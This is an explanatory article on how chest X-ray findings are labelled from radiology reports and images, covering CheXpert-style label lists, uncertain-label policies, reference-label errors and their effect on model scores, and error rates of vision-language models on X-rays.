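An X-ray can show that part of a lung is white, but deciding that the cause is an infection usually takes other evidence, such as a fever or a blood test result. *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters when people label images. Six radiologists in Copenhagen, with between one and 16 years' experience, labelled the same 100 chest X-rays without any clinical information. Their labels ranged from broad descriptions, such as "decreased translucency" (an area whiter than it should be), to specific interpretations, such as "infectious infiltrate".

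The two novices used "decreased translucency" on 31 to 51 of the X-rays and "infectious infiltrate" on at most two. The two most experienced radiologists never used "decreased translucency" and used "infectious infiltrate" on 13 to 30. Much of this difference comes from readers giving the same shadow different names. When Li and colleagues counted "decreased translucency" together with all the narrower labels beneath it, positive agreement was 0.84. Positive agreement is the share of X-rays where a label was used on which readers agreed in using it.

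Even the two most experienced radiologists, who used the interpretive label "infectious infiltrate" most, had a positive agreement of only 0.14 on it. Across all six readers, positive agreement was above 0.50 for both pneumothorax and pleural effusion, which need almost no information beyond the image. The figures are rough because there were only 100 X-rays and two readers at each experience level, but the gap is wide. A model's score on pneumonia therefore partly depends on how willing the people who set the reference standard were to name a cause.

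### "No Finding" does not mean normal

The CheXpert labeller does not look for a normal X-ray. It marks "No Finding" as positive when none of the 12 abnormalities on the list is positive or uncertain, and Support Devices is not one of the 12. By this rule, all of these invented Impressions count as "No Finding":

- "Moderate hiatal hernia." (Part of the stomach has moved up into the chest.)
- "Endotracheal tube in place. Lungs clear."
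- "No change since yesterday."

The third is the most misleading, because yesterday's X-ray may have shown severe disease.

*PadChest* (2019), which describes a Spanish dataset with a much longer list of findings, has a stricter rule. A report counts as "Normal" only if it contains a sentence describing normality and has no label for any finding or diagnosis. A report that mentions only a lack of change is labelled "Unchanged". Before training an image model, users are meant to replace that label with the ones from the patient's earlier X-ray, or delete it if there is no earlier X-ray.

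"No Finding" also depends on the accuracy of every other label, because a labeller that misses the only abnormality in a report will also wrongly mark "No Finding". In Irvin and colleagues' own test of report labelling, "No Finding" had the lowest detection F1 of the 14 labels, at 0.769. Agreement with the image was lower: when Jain and colleagues compared report labels with image labels, "No Finding" had an F1 of 0.381 and a kappa of 0.292.

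A model that assigns each of the 14 labels independently can also return both "No Finding" and "Pleural Effusion", which contradict each other. Computing "No Finding" from the other labels prevents this, but the label still accounts only for findings on the list.

### When blank counts as absent

Counting a blank label as absent is safer for some findings than for others. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) includes 650 examinations that annotators labelled once from the images and once from the reports. Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is marked absent in the image labels for 640 of them. The two people who labelled the reports found it explicitly ruled out in only 121 and 131, and left about 80% blank. Counting those blanks as absent is nearly always right, because radiologists rarely leave a pneumothorax out of a report.

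For pleural effusion, the image labels are positive in 136 examinations, but the two report annotators marked only 92 and 93 as positive. At least 43 examinations with an effusion on the image therefore had no positive label from the report. Few of these were labelled uncertain, as the annotators used that label only three and six times. In the rest, the report either ruled out an effusion or did not mention one.

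The number of blanks also depends on which part of the report the labeller reads. CheXpert's labels come from the Impression alone. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes labels taken from the Impression if there is one, otherwise from the Findings section, and otherwise from the last section of the report. If a radiologist mentions a small effusion under Findings but not in the Impression, the label is blank in both datasets. Local reporting habits also affect the number of blanks. Radiologists' reports in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, a study of emergency patients in Seoul, had a median length of five words, which leaves most of any list blank.

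*CLEAR* (2025), a method for evaluating reports, has radiologists choose one of five labels for each condition and separately record whether the report mentions it. The four label states combine these two judgements. Keeping them separate distinguishes a condition that is probably absent, because the report doesn't mention it, from one that the radiologist looked for and ruled out.

### Turning "uncertain" into yes or no

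How uncertain labels are handled can change a count more than any labelling error. In the CheXpert training set, the prevalence of pneumonia is 2.4% if uncertain labels count as negative and 10.8% if they count as positive.

Irvin and colleagues tested five policies for training an image model on these labels:

- **Ignore.** The training skips the uncertain label but uses the examination's other labels.
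- **Zeros.** Uncertain counts as negative.
- **Ones.** Uncertain counts as positive.
- **Self-training.** A model trained with the first policy estimates a probability for each uncertain label, and training continues with those estimates in place of the uncertain labels.
- **Separate class.** The model learns to predict positive, negative and uncertain as three different answers. For the final score, the program drops "uncertain" and rescales the other two. If the model gives 0.3 to positive, 0.1 to negative and 0.6 to uncertain, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

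They measured AUC on the 200 examinations with radiologists' image labels, so these are results for image labelling.

| Policy | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural Effusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 | 0.889 |
| Zeros | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.889 |
| Ones | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.893 |
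| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.894 |
| Separate class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 | 0.895 |

The policies have almost identical averages, but the best one differs by finding. The difference between the best and worst policy was statistically significant for only two findings. Treating uncertain labels as positive beat treating them as negative for atelectasis, and giving them a separate class beat ignoring them for cardiomegaly. Many uncertain cardiomegaly labels come from borderline hearts, described in wording such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", so ignoring these labels removes the hard cases from training. Consolidation has nearly twice as many uncertain labels as positive ones, yet ignoring the uncertain ones hardly lowers the AUC.

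For their final model, Irvin and colleagues counted uncertain labels as positive for atelectasis and edema, treated them as a separate class for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion, and used self-training for consolidation. They chose these policies using the same 200 examinations, so a different sample might have favoured others.

*Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) describes a softer version that turns an uncertain label into a value between 0 and 1. The resulting group of models reached an average AUC of 0.940 on the same five findings. Some of that gain may come from the other main change, building the tree of labels into the training.

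All these policies require the training labels to still mark uncertain findings as uncertain. A labeller that returns only yes or no has already applied one of the policies.

### Findings with no entry

Irvin and colleagues illustrate their labeller with a Stanford report that describes a net-like pattern in the lungs, possibly from infection or long-standing scarring, as well as worn joints in the lower spine and old rib fractures. The output is positive for lung opacity and fracture and uncertain for pneumonia, which is correct under the rules. But the list has no entry for scarring or worn joints, so the output omits the possible scarring and the spinal finding.

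The list records that a device is present but not its position, which is the most important detail. A breathing tube that has gone too far can enter the airway of one lung and leave the other without air, yet the X-ray is labelled Support Devices, positive, just as it would be if the tube were in the right place. The list also has no field for size or change over time, so a sliver of air beside the lung and a complete collapse are both labelled Pneumothorax.

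Researchers in the Seoul study checked the CT scans of 478 emergency department patients for 15 findings chosen in advance, and ten of these have no CheXpert entry of their own. They include emphysema (destroyed air spaces in the lung), which 84 patients had, and fluid around the heart, which 59 had. One patient had free air in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel, and none of the five vision-language models in the study reported it. Some of these conditions are hard or impossible to see on an X-ray, so the CT counts overstate what an X-ray labeller could have found.

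### What restricted decoding fixes and hides

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each based on the probabilities it assigns to all the tokens in its vocabulary. In restricted decoding, also called constrained or guided decoding, a program works out before each choice which tokens could still lead to a permitted answer and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the permitted states are "present", "absent" and "uncertain", the model cannot write "possible".

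This removes the parsing errors that lost so many of Qwen1.5-72B's pneumonia labels in Dorfner and colleagues' test, and it prevents invented finding names. *RadPRISM* (2026) describes a typical setup for chest X-ray reports. The model has to follow a strict template. A program then checks the output, rejects any field that is not in the template and, after a failure, reruns the model with more reasoning.

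These checks cover only the form of the answer. The software in *GreenRFM* would accept zeros for all 18 of its findings, whatever the report contained.

The filter can also turn a correct reading into a wrong label. Suppose a report describes a "moderate hiatal hernia" and, without a filter, the model would give a 90% probability to "hiatal hernia", 6% to "Lung Lesion" and 4% to "Enlarged Cardiomediastinum". If the program requires a finding from the list, it blocks the first answer and rescales the rest, so "Lung Lesion" rises to 60%. The record then contains a lung lesion that nobody described, with no sign that the model's most probable answer was blocked. If the program allows an empty record, the hernia is left out.

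The remedy is to permit answers other than the listed findings. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) describes a system that first sorts reports by type of examination and then fills in a matching template. Each sorting step offers its normal options plus reserved answers, such as "none of the listed options" and "no findings". A chest X-ray labeller could offer "other finding" and "cannot tell" in the same way.

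The labeller in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) reads one sentence at a time and names each finding in its own words, so it can report a hernia by name. A filter limits only the location and other attributes to fixed vocabularies. Free naming makes scoring harder, because under the strict measure a finding is correct only if its name, presence and exact location all match the reference.

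### Longer lists

Zhang and colleagues grouped the findings in 3,000 MIMIC-CXR reports and then added seven labels to CheXpert's 14: emphysema, interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue), calcification, abnormalities of the windpipe and airways, cavities and cysts, abnormal lung vessels, and other abnormalities of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. The longer list still has no label for a hernia and puts all hardware under one label.

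Their first prompt did worse on the seven new labels than on the original 14, with average F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.81 in report labelling. Its F1 for the windpipe and airways was 0.125, which is consistent with finding one case out of eight. After the prompt changes, both groups of labels averaged about 0.96 on the reports used for tuning.

The Seoul researchers trained a report labeller for 76 categories. Checking that many against an independent reference standard takes a lot of work, and their comparison with CT covered only the 15 findings described above.

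Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *Med-AR*, used a prompt with about 150 findings plus an open "other_findings" field. To test how reproducible such labels are, they ran seven LLMs, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, on the same 1,000 reports. All seven models marked about 98% of the possible labels absent, so they measured agreement by kappa. Average kappa between pairs of models was 0.83, and it rose to 0.87 when they merged related labels into broader groups.

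Part of the disagreement between models was only about names. When a model did not use "solitary_pulmonary_nodule", it used "nodules" in 96% of cases, and when it did not use "effusion", it used "pleural_effusion" in 95%. But merging such labels closed only about a quarter of the gap to perfect agreement. Prabhu and colleagues kept consolidation, pneumonia and edema separate because the models disagreed about the findings themselves, as radiologists do.

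The open field caught findings that the list lacked, but the models were less consistent in using it. The seven models produced 5,586 different labels, and all seven used only 193 of them. Many of the rest were variants such as "chest_tube" and "chest_tubes". Kappa across all seven models was 0.56 for the open field, compared with 0.79 to 0.98 for the groups of listed findings. The models also disagreed about "artifacts", a vague label on the list. At least one model assigned it in 228 reports, but a majority did so in only 92, partly because GLM 5.1 often added it to reports of tubes and other devices. An "other" option needs its own definition and test.

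These figures measure agreement among the seven models, which could all make the same mistake. No radiologist checked the labels, and findings that a report does not mention count as absent. A longer list also brings back the problem of rare findings. Prabhu and colleagues trained image models only on labels present in more than 0.02% of the training images, or roughly 30 X-rays, which left 110 labels for MIMIC-CXR and 115 for CheXpert.

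### The cost of moving between lists

Combining datasets or comparing labellers requires translating one list of findings into another. A long list can be converted into a short one, but this discards detail.

| Label in a longer list | Nearest CheXpert label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, pacemaker (Prabhu and colleagues) | Support Devices | The type of device disappears |
| Solitary pulmonary nodule (Prabhu and colleagues) | Lung Lesion | Nodules and masses become one label |
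| Emphysema (Zhang and colleagues) | None | The finding disappears, and the report may become "No Finding" |

The label "Support Devices" doesn't record whether the device was a pacemaker or a chest tube, so finding out requires going back to the reports.

Lists of similar length can differ in the findings they cover as much as long and short ones do. CheX-GPT has 13 labels, including overinflated lungs, air under the skin and air under the diaphragm, none of which CheXpert has. CheX-GPT has no label for pneumonia or support devices, both of which CheXpert includes. The two labellers can be compared only on the labels they share, and an average F1 over those labels is a different measure from the average over either full list.

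Merging datasets can also introduce wrong labels. If one hospital's labels cover emphysema and another's do not, the second hospital's patients have unknown values for emphysema. A program that fills the empty column with zeros labels all of them negative, including patients with emphysema noted in their reports.

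## When the reference labels are themselves wrong

Researchers usually score an image model against labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. Some tests of vision-language models, such as HalluCXR, also treat automatic labels as correct. A wrong label lowers the score of a model that is right and raises the score of one that makes the same mistake.

In *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, Abdalla and Fine treat noise in the list of findings and noise in the labels as separate problems. Label noise arises when people and programs apply the list to a particular X-ray.

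### From the X-ray to the label

Errors can enter the labels when a radiologist decides what the X-ray shows and writes down what the treating doctor needs to know, when a program reads all or part of that text, and when a researcher converts the program's output into yes-or-no values.

Radiologists disagree about what the X-ray itself shows. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two board-certified radiologists check the public labels of 240 X-rays, half from MIMIC-CXR and half from CheXpert. On 47 of them, one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it. In 40 of those cases, the radiologist who rejected the label saw no abnormality or could not make out the finding. Most of these disputes concerned pneumonia, pneumothorax and pleural effusion, which can be faint.

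The radiologist's report also depends on the patient's history and earlier X-rays. For CheXpert's 500 test examinations, Jain and colleagues counted how often the labels a radiologist assigned from the report's Impression differed from five radiologists' vote on the image, and in which direction.

| Finding | On the image, not in the report | In the report, not on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 101 | 15 |
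| Lung Opacity | 100 | 50 |
| Atelectasis | 75 | 31 |
| Support Devices | 53 | 13 |
| Edema | 26 | 49 |
| Pleural Effusion | 11 | 65 |
| Fracture | 3 | 21 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 13 |

Radiologists often leave some findings out of their reports because they consider them old or unimportant. But they tend to include effusion and edema, because they carry these findings over from earlier X-rays. They may do the same with fractures and pneumothoraces, since it is easier to spot something when you know where it was.

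The direction of the disagreement between reports and images can change from one dataset to another. In the 650 examinations described in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, the images showed more effusions than the reports mentioned. Hospitals differ in which findings their reports mention, and readers differ in how small an effusion they count. Error rates measured on one dataset are therefore a poor guide to correcting the labels in another.

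The right label also depends on what it is used for. A patient with a trace of fluid left over from last week does have an effusion, so the report label is better for counting patients with effusions. But a model that receives a single X-ray does not have last week's image, so the vote on the image is a fairer test of image labelling.

People also disagree about what a report means. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2023), six people labelled 200 Danish reports without seeing the images, choosing from 63 labels for positive findings. The reference standard was the labels that at least two of three experienced radiologists had chosen. The study measured agreement using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

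| Reader | Positive findings | Negative findings |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 6 years' experience | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Medical student near graduation | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Doctor from another specialty | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Radiographer with 15 years' experience | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Radiographers take the X-rays but do not normally write the reports. All six readers did better on negative findings than on positive ones. The majority vote of the six left 122 labels without a match in the reference standard, compared with 201 to 234 for each reader alone. Readers would probably agree more on a list of 14 findings than on one this long.

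A label that is correct for the examination can also be wrong for one of its images. Rafferty and Rajan point out that most labelling programs assign one set of labels to the whole examination. If a small effusion shows only on the side view, the frontal image is still labelled positive, and a model that sees only the frontal image and reports no effusion is scored as having missed it.

### What the labelling program adds

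Rafferty and Rajan chose 240 X-rays by label, 20 for each of six labels in each dataset. Their two radiologists agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels. The table gives both radiologists' figures.

| Public label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural Effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
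| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung Lesion | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

The X-rays were sampled by label, so the figures for the five abnormalities estimate the labels' PPV. They don't measure how many cases the labels miss, and each is based on only 20 X-rays.

Rafferty and Rajan also compared the disputed labels with the original reports. The report supported the radiologists in 61 MIMIC-CXR cases and the label in eight. For CheXpert, the counts were 64 and five. The MIMIC-CXR counts contain a small error, since the categories add up to 74 cases but there were only 71. One X-ray was labelled "Pneumonia" although its report read "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", and both radiologists rejected the label.

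On this evidence, the labelling program causes most of the errors, which is hard to reconcile with direct tests of report labelling. The CheXpert rules had an F1 of 0.836 for positive labels in Yu and colleagues' test, and a program with a PPV of 50% cannot have an F1 above 0.67. Two features of the audit probably explain part of the difference. It gives difficult labels such as pneumothorax as much weight as easy ones. Rafferty and Rajan also took "Lung Lesion" to mean lung cancer, so a correct label for a harmless nodule could look wrong to their radiologists.

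Comparing two labelling programs on the same reports also exposes errors, but it doesn't show which program is wrong. Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration*, ran the CheXpert rules and CheXbert on reports from MIMIC-CXR and from the Boston veterans' health system. The programs disagreed about cardiomegaly on 39.1% of the MIMIC-CXR examinations and 13.7% of the veterans' examinations, and about pneumothorax on 44.1% and 3.1%.

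The programs disagreed about whether a lung had collapsed far less often than 44.1% of the time. Their labels differed on 100,543 examinations, but the CheXpert rules found only 10,358 pneumothoraces in MIMIC-CXR, and CheXbert agreed on 8,461 of them. In nearly all the other cases, one program must have recorded the finding as ruled out or uncertain while the other left it blank. Most of these disagreements disappear when researchers turn the labels into yes or no.

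Disagreements about positive labels remain. On the veterans' X-rays, the CheXpert rules labelled 31,461 images positive for cardiomegaly and CheXbert labelled 21,151. For Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, the counts were 33,970 and 7,466. Chandrashekar and colleagues then measured one image model's AUC for labelling the same X-rays against each set of labels.

| Finding | Scored against CheXpert labels | Scored against CheXbert labels |
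|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.753 | 0.862 |
| Pneumonia | 0.683 | 0.755 |
| Consolidation | 0.746 | 0.811 |
| Edema | 0.794 | 0.854 |
| Pleural Effusion | 0.920 | 0.927 |
| Atelectasis | 0.801 | 0.802 |

Changing the labels shifted the cardiomegaly score by 0.109, whereas switching to a model that had topped the CheXpert leaderboard shifted it by only 0.011. A ranking of image models can therefore depend more on the choice of labeller than on the models.

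CheXbert's labels are probably better, because they more often matched a diagnosis in the patient's record within a week of the X-ray. But Chandrashekar and colleagues say they built their image model with CheXbert labels, so the model may have scored higher partly because it had learned CheXbert's mistakes.

### REVEAL-CXR

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) created the REVEAL-CXR benchmark, which tests labels from newer language models against the judgement of many more radiologists. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) describe it in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*.

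GPT-4o listed the abnormal findings in 13,735 reports. Phi-4-Reasoning, a smaller model running on local computers, then matched each finding to one of 12 labels or to "None". The team sampled 1,000 examinations that each had at least one label. Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries reviewed them, with three radiologists assigned to each examination. They saw the X-ray and the suggested labels but not the report, and chose "Agree all", "Agree mostly" or "Disagree".

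In 619 of the 1,000 examinations (61.9%), the majority of radiologists did not choose "Agree all". This is not the LLMs' error rate, because the instructions were to choose "Agree mostly" when the labels were plausible but a finding was subtle or open to interpretation. The radiologists did not use the two lower options consistently, so the team counted both as disagreement. Each verdict also covered all of an examination's labels together, so one doubtful finding was enough to reject an otherwise correct set, and 70% of the examinations had two or more labels.

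The figure also does not isolate errors in reading the reports. If GPT-4o correctly recorded a nodule that the reporting radiologist had mentioned but the reviewers could not see, the case still counts as a disagreement.

The reviewers agreed with each other less than the published kappa of 0.622 for their overall verdicts suggests. The team compared each radiologist with a majority that included that radiologist's own vote. Three people voting by coin toss would each match such a majority 75% of the time, because a vote is in the minority only if both others go against it, and their kappa would be 0.5. Assuming that about 40% of votes were "Agree all", a kappa of 0.622 calculated this way corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.25 between any two radiologists.

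Kappa was between 0.744 and 0.809 for eight of the 12 labels, including pneumothorax and pleural effusion. It was 0.709 for lung nodules, 0.651 for aneurysm and 0.634 for lymphadenopathy. These figures are inflated in the same way, because they include each radiologist's own vote. The reviewers also started from the same suggestions and could choose "Agree all" to keep the LLM's list unchanged, which probably made their answers more alike.

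Airspace opacity, in which fluid, pus, blood or cells fill the air spaces, had the lowest kappa, 0.484. The label is broad, and the prompt for Phi-4 gave atelectasis, pneumonia and hemorrhage as examples of it. The reviewers' final labels included airspace opacity in 85% of the examinations, so disputes about it probably account for many of the 619 rejections.

The final benchmark has 200 examinations, half of them public and half held back for testing models. The team chose them from the 381 that at least two reviewers had fully agreed with, giving priority to rare findings and then to examinations with several findings. This selection limits the benchmark in two ways:

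- **It has no normal X-rays.** Every examination has one to four findings, so the benchmark cannot show how often a model invents a finding on a normal X-ray.
- **It excludes the most disputed cases.** Wei, Flanders and colleagues argue that difficult cases are valuable because they reveal a model's limits, but their rule removed the examinations on which reviewers most often rejected the labels. A model will probably score higher on the benchmark than it would on all 1,000.

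### Predicting the image from the report

In 2021, Jain and colleagues tried to close the gap between report labels and image labels. Their labeller, VisualCheXbert, reads a report and predicts what radiologists would mark on the X-ray. They trained an image model on the CheXpert dataset and ran it on the MIMIC-CXR X-rays. They then trained a BERT model to predict the image model's output from the report's Impression and, for each finding, fitted a simple statistical model that turned BERT's 14 outputs into a yes or no.

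VisualCheXbert had an average F1 of 0.68 over eight findings when scored against the five radiologists' vote on the 500 test images. The CheXpert rules scored 0.54, and a radiologist reading the Impression scored between 0.47 and 0.56. VisualCheXbert beat the radiologist because it had learned which findings often occur together. For example, the odds that the image shows a lung opacity are 4.4 times as high when the report mentions an effusion.

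Much of VisualCheXbert's improvement over the CheXpert rules is less impressive than it looks. Nearly half of it came from Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.73. More than half of the test images had that finding, so answering "present" every time would have scored 0.67. For pleural effusion, VisualCheXbert scored 0.65, while the radiologist's best-case score was 0.71. Jain and colleagues also fitted the last step on the test examinations, leaving out one at a time, so the method might do worse at another hospital.

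Labels like these are hard to check because VisualCheXbert can mark an opacity that the report never mentions. The image model that supplied its training labels had learned from labels produced by the CheXpert rules, so some of the rules' errors may have passed into VisualCheXbert's labels.

### How wrong labels distort a score

When some reference labels are wrong, a model's measured sensitivity can be calculated from the prevalence p, the model's true sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and the labeller's sensitivity SeL and specificity SpL. This assumes that the errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to be wrong on the X-rays that the labeller got wrong.

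The X-rays that the labeller marks positive fall into two groups. Real cases make up a share p·SeL of all X-rays, and false positives make up (1−p)(1−SpL). The model marks a share Se of the real cases and a share 1−Sp of the false positives. Its measured sensitivity is the number it marks in both groups, divided by the size of both groups:

```
                        p·Se·SeL + (1−p)(1−Sp)(1−SpL)
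observed sensitivity = -------------------------------
                            p·SeL + (1−p)(1−SpL)
```

Suppose a perfect model examines 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show the finding. The labeller misses none of them but has a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly marks 45 of the other 900. The model finds all 100 real cases, but the reference standard contains 145 positives. The model's observed sensitivity is therefore 100/145, or 69%, and its F1 is 0.82. If the labeller's specificity is 90%, it wrongly marks 90 X-rays and the model's observed sensitivity falls to 100/190, or 53%.

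A perfect model's observed sensitivity equals the labeller's PPV, so it depends heavily on prevalence. The next table gives this sensitivity for a labeller that misses nothing, at three prevalences close to those of pneumonia, pneumothorax and pleural effusion in CheXpert's training set.

| Labeller's specificity | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 92% | 99% |
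| 95% | 29% | 69% | 93% |
| 90% | 17% | 53% | 87% |

For a rare finding, even a labeller with 99% specificity makes a perfect image model appear to miss a third of cases. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists accepted only 20% to 40% of the pneumothorax labels. If those X-rays were typical, a perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of 20% to 40% for pneumothorax.

Wrong labels can also hide differences between models. If a finding has a prevalence of 10% and the labeller has 100% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% has an observed sensitivity of 52%, while a perfect model has 53%. Their observed specificities would still differ, at 90% and 100%.

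For common findings, the labeller's misses matter more because they lower the model's observed specificity. Support devices, for example, are present in 56% of CheXpert's training examinations. If a labeller missed a tenth of them and made no other errors, a perfect model's detections of the missed devices would count as false positives, and its observed specificity would be 89%.

### When shared errors inflate a score

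Wrong labels can raise a model's score if the model makes the same mistakes as the labeller. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays with 100 real cases and 45 false labels, a model that reproduced every label would have an observed sensitivity and specificity of 100%, although 31% of the findings it assigned would be false. A perfect model would have an observed sensitivity of 69%.

Shared false positives inflate the observed sensitivity only if they are very frequent. When the labeller misses nothing, the observed sensitivity is a weighted average of the rate at which the model marks real cases and the rate at which it repeats the labeller's false positives. It exceeds the true sensitivity only if the model repeats false positives at a higher rate than it marks real cases.

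Shared misses inflate observed sensitivity much more easily. Suppose the labeller finds 80 of the 100 real cases and makes no false positives, and the model also finds 80. If their misses are independent, the model's observed sensitivity is 80%, its true value. If the labeller also missed 10 of the 20 cases the model misses, the model finds 70 of the 80 labelled cases and scores 88%. If the labeller missed the same 20 cases, the model scores 100%. Overlap is likely, since a small effusion is both hard for an image model to detect and easy for a radiologist to leave out of the report.

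A model is more likely to share errors with its reference labels if it was trained on the same kind of labels. Since intensive-care reports often omit an enlarged heart, an image model trained on labels from those reports could learn not to mark cardiomegaly when it detects a breathing tube. That omission would match test labels from the same hospital and be scored as correct. Report labelling has the same problem when researchers train a small model on a large model's labels and then score it against more labels from the large model.

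Dental researchers have studied this problem too. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* describes an experiment on detecting tartar in X-rays, in which the researchers deliberately made the boxes around the tartar too large or too small. They concluded that testing on noisy data may hide the effects of noisy training data.

Errors can also be linked by patient age, since the tools that AuntMinnie covered label older patients' reports less accurately. Rafferty and Rajan found that an image model had a lower AUC for patients over 65 than for those aged 40 to 64 in all three datasets they checked. In CheXpert, for example, the AUC was 0.746 for the older group and 0.883 for the younger. They scored the model mostly against automatic labels, so their test cannot separate the model's errors on older patients from errors in those patients' labels.

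## How vision-language models label the image, and where they fail

Models that label the X-ray image make far more errors than models that label the written report. All scores below are for image labelling. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the model versions and dates matter.

### Matching, asking and describing

CheXzero (2022) and BiomedCLIP (2023) label an image by matching it with text. Each has one network that converts an image into a long list of numbers and another that converts text into a list of the same length. The developers train the networks on pairs of images and texts, which for CheXzero are chest X-rays and their reports, until an image and its own text produce similar lists and mismatched pairs do not. To label a new X-ray, a program compares the X-ray's list with the list for a phrase such as "pleural effusion", usually by cosine similarity, which is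 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If the similarity is above a cut-off, the program assigns the finding. The method needs no labelled X-rays and accepts any phrase.

The cut-off is one source of error. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses 0.5 for every finding with BiomedCLIP and describes it as above chance. But a cosine similarity of 0.5 does not mean that a finding is more likely present than absent, and a cut-off that suits effusions may be wrong for fractures. AUC measures only ranking, so a model can have a good AUC and still have a bad cut-off. Matching can also lose fine detail. CheXzero shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 49 squares. *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) says this may be why it does poorly on subtle findings.

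Users can ask conversational models such as GPT-4o a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. An image encoder turns the X-ray into tokens, which the language model receives together with the question. The label depends on whether "Yes" or "No" gets the higher probability. Some errors have nothing to do with the X-ray. A model may favour one answer whatever the image shows, and rewording the question can make it favour the other. Default settings often pick the next word partly at random, so the same X-ray can get different answers.

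The remaining method is to have the model write a description or a full report, which a person or a report labeller then converts to labels. This adds the errors of report labelling to the model's own. The model may also leave out a finding that it would have confirmed if asked, and a program that treats unmentioned findings as absent then records a miss.

Labelling can also hide errors in the text. *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of four models from June 2024 on 247 X-rays, most with an obvious abnormality. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 30 left-right errors and GPT-4o made 21. The CheXpert label set does not record which side a finding is on, so a labeller could mark many of those descriptions correct.

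### HalluCXR's design and error rates

Wang and Li ran six models on 856 frontal X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR, using three prompts for each image, which gave 15,408 answers. The prompts asked for a description of all findings, whether a named finding was present, or a differential diagnosis (a list of possible causes). A program searched each answer for the 12 abnormalities in the CheXpert label set, allowing for negation, and compared them with the labels that software had taken from the radiologists' reports. It counted a finding as invented if the answer named it but it was not in the labels, and as missed if it was labelled positive but the answer left it out. Naming a finding with an uncertain label did not count as an error.

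Depending on the model, 61.9% to 82.3% of answers contained at least one error. The table shows this share by the number of positive findings on the X-ray.

| Model | None ("normal") | One | Two or three | Four or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP (2023) | 7.6% | 81.1% | 75.5% | 65.7% | 61.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B (2024) | 69.3% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 54.0% | 78.8% | 76.2% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
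| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 89.1% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 71.2% |
| InternVL2 6B (2024) | 70.8% | 85.1% | 76.8% | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B (2024) | 43.4% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 82.3% |

The models tended to report common findings that were not there and miss rarer ones. They wrongly reported lung opacity 29.6% of the time, pleural effusion 28.2% and cardiomegaly 24.1%. They missed 79.8% of cases of enlarged cardiomediastinum, 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. The miss rates are rough, because only 21 of the X-rays had a pneumothorax and 18 had a fracture.

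Error rates also depended on the prompt.

| Model | Description | Yes or no | Differential diagnosis | Balanced accuracy on yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 74.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 52.7% |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% | Not published |
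| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% | 54.8% |

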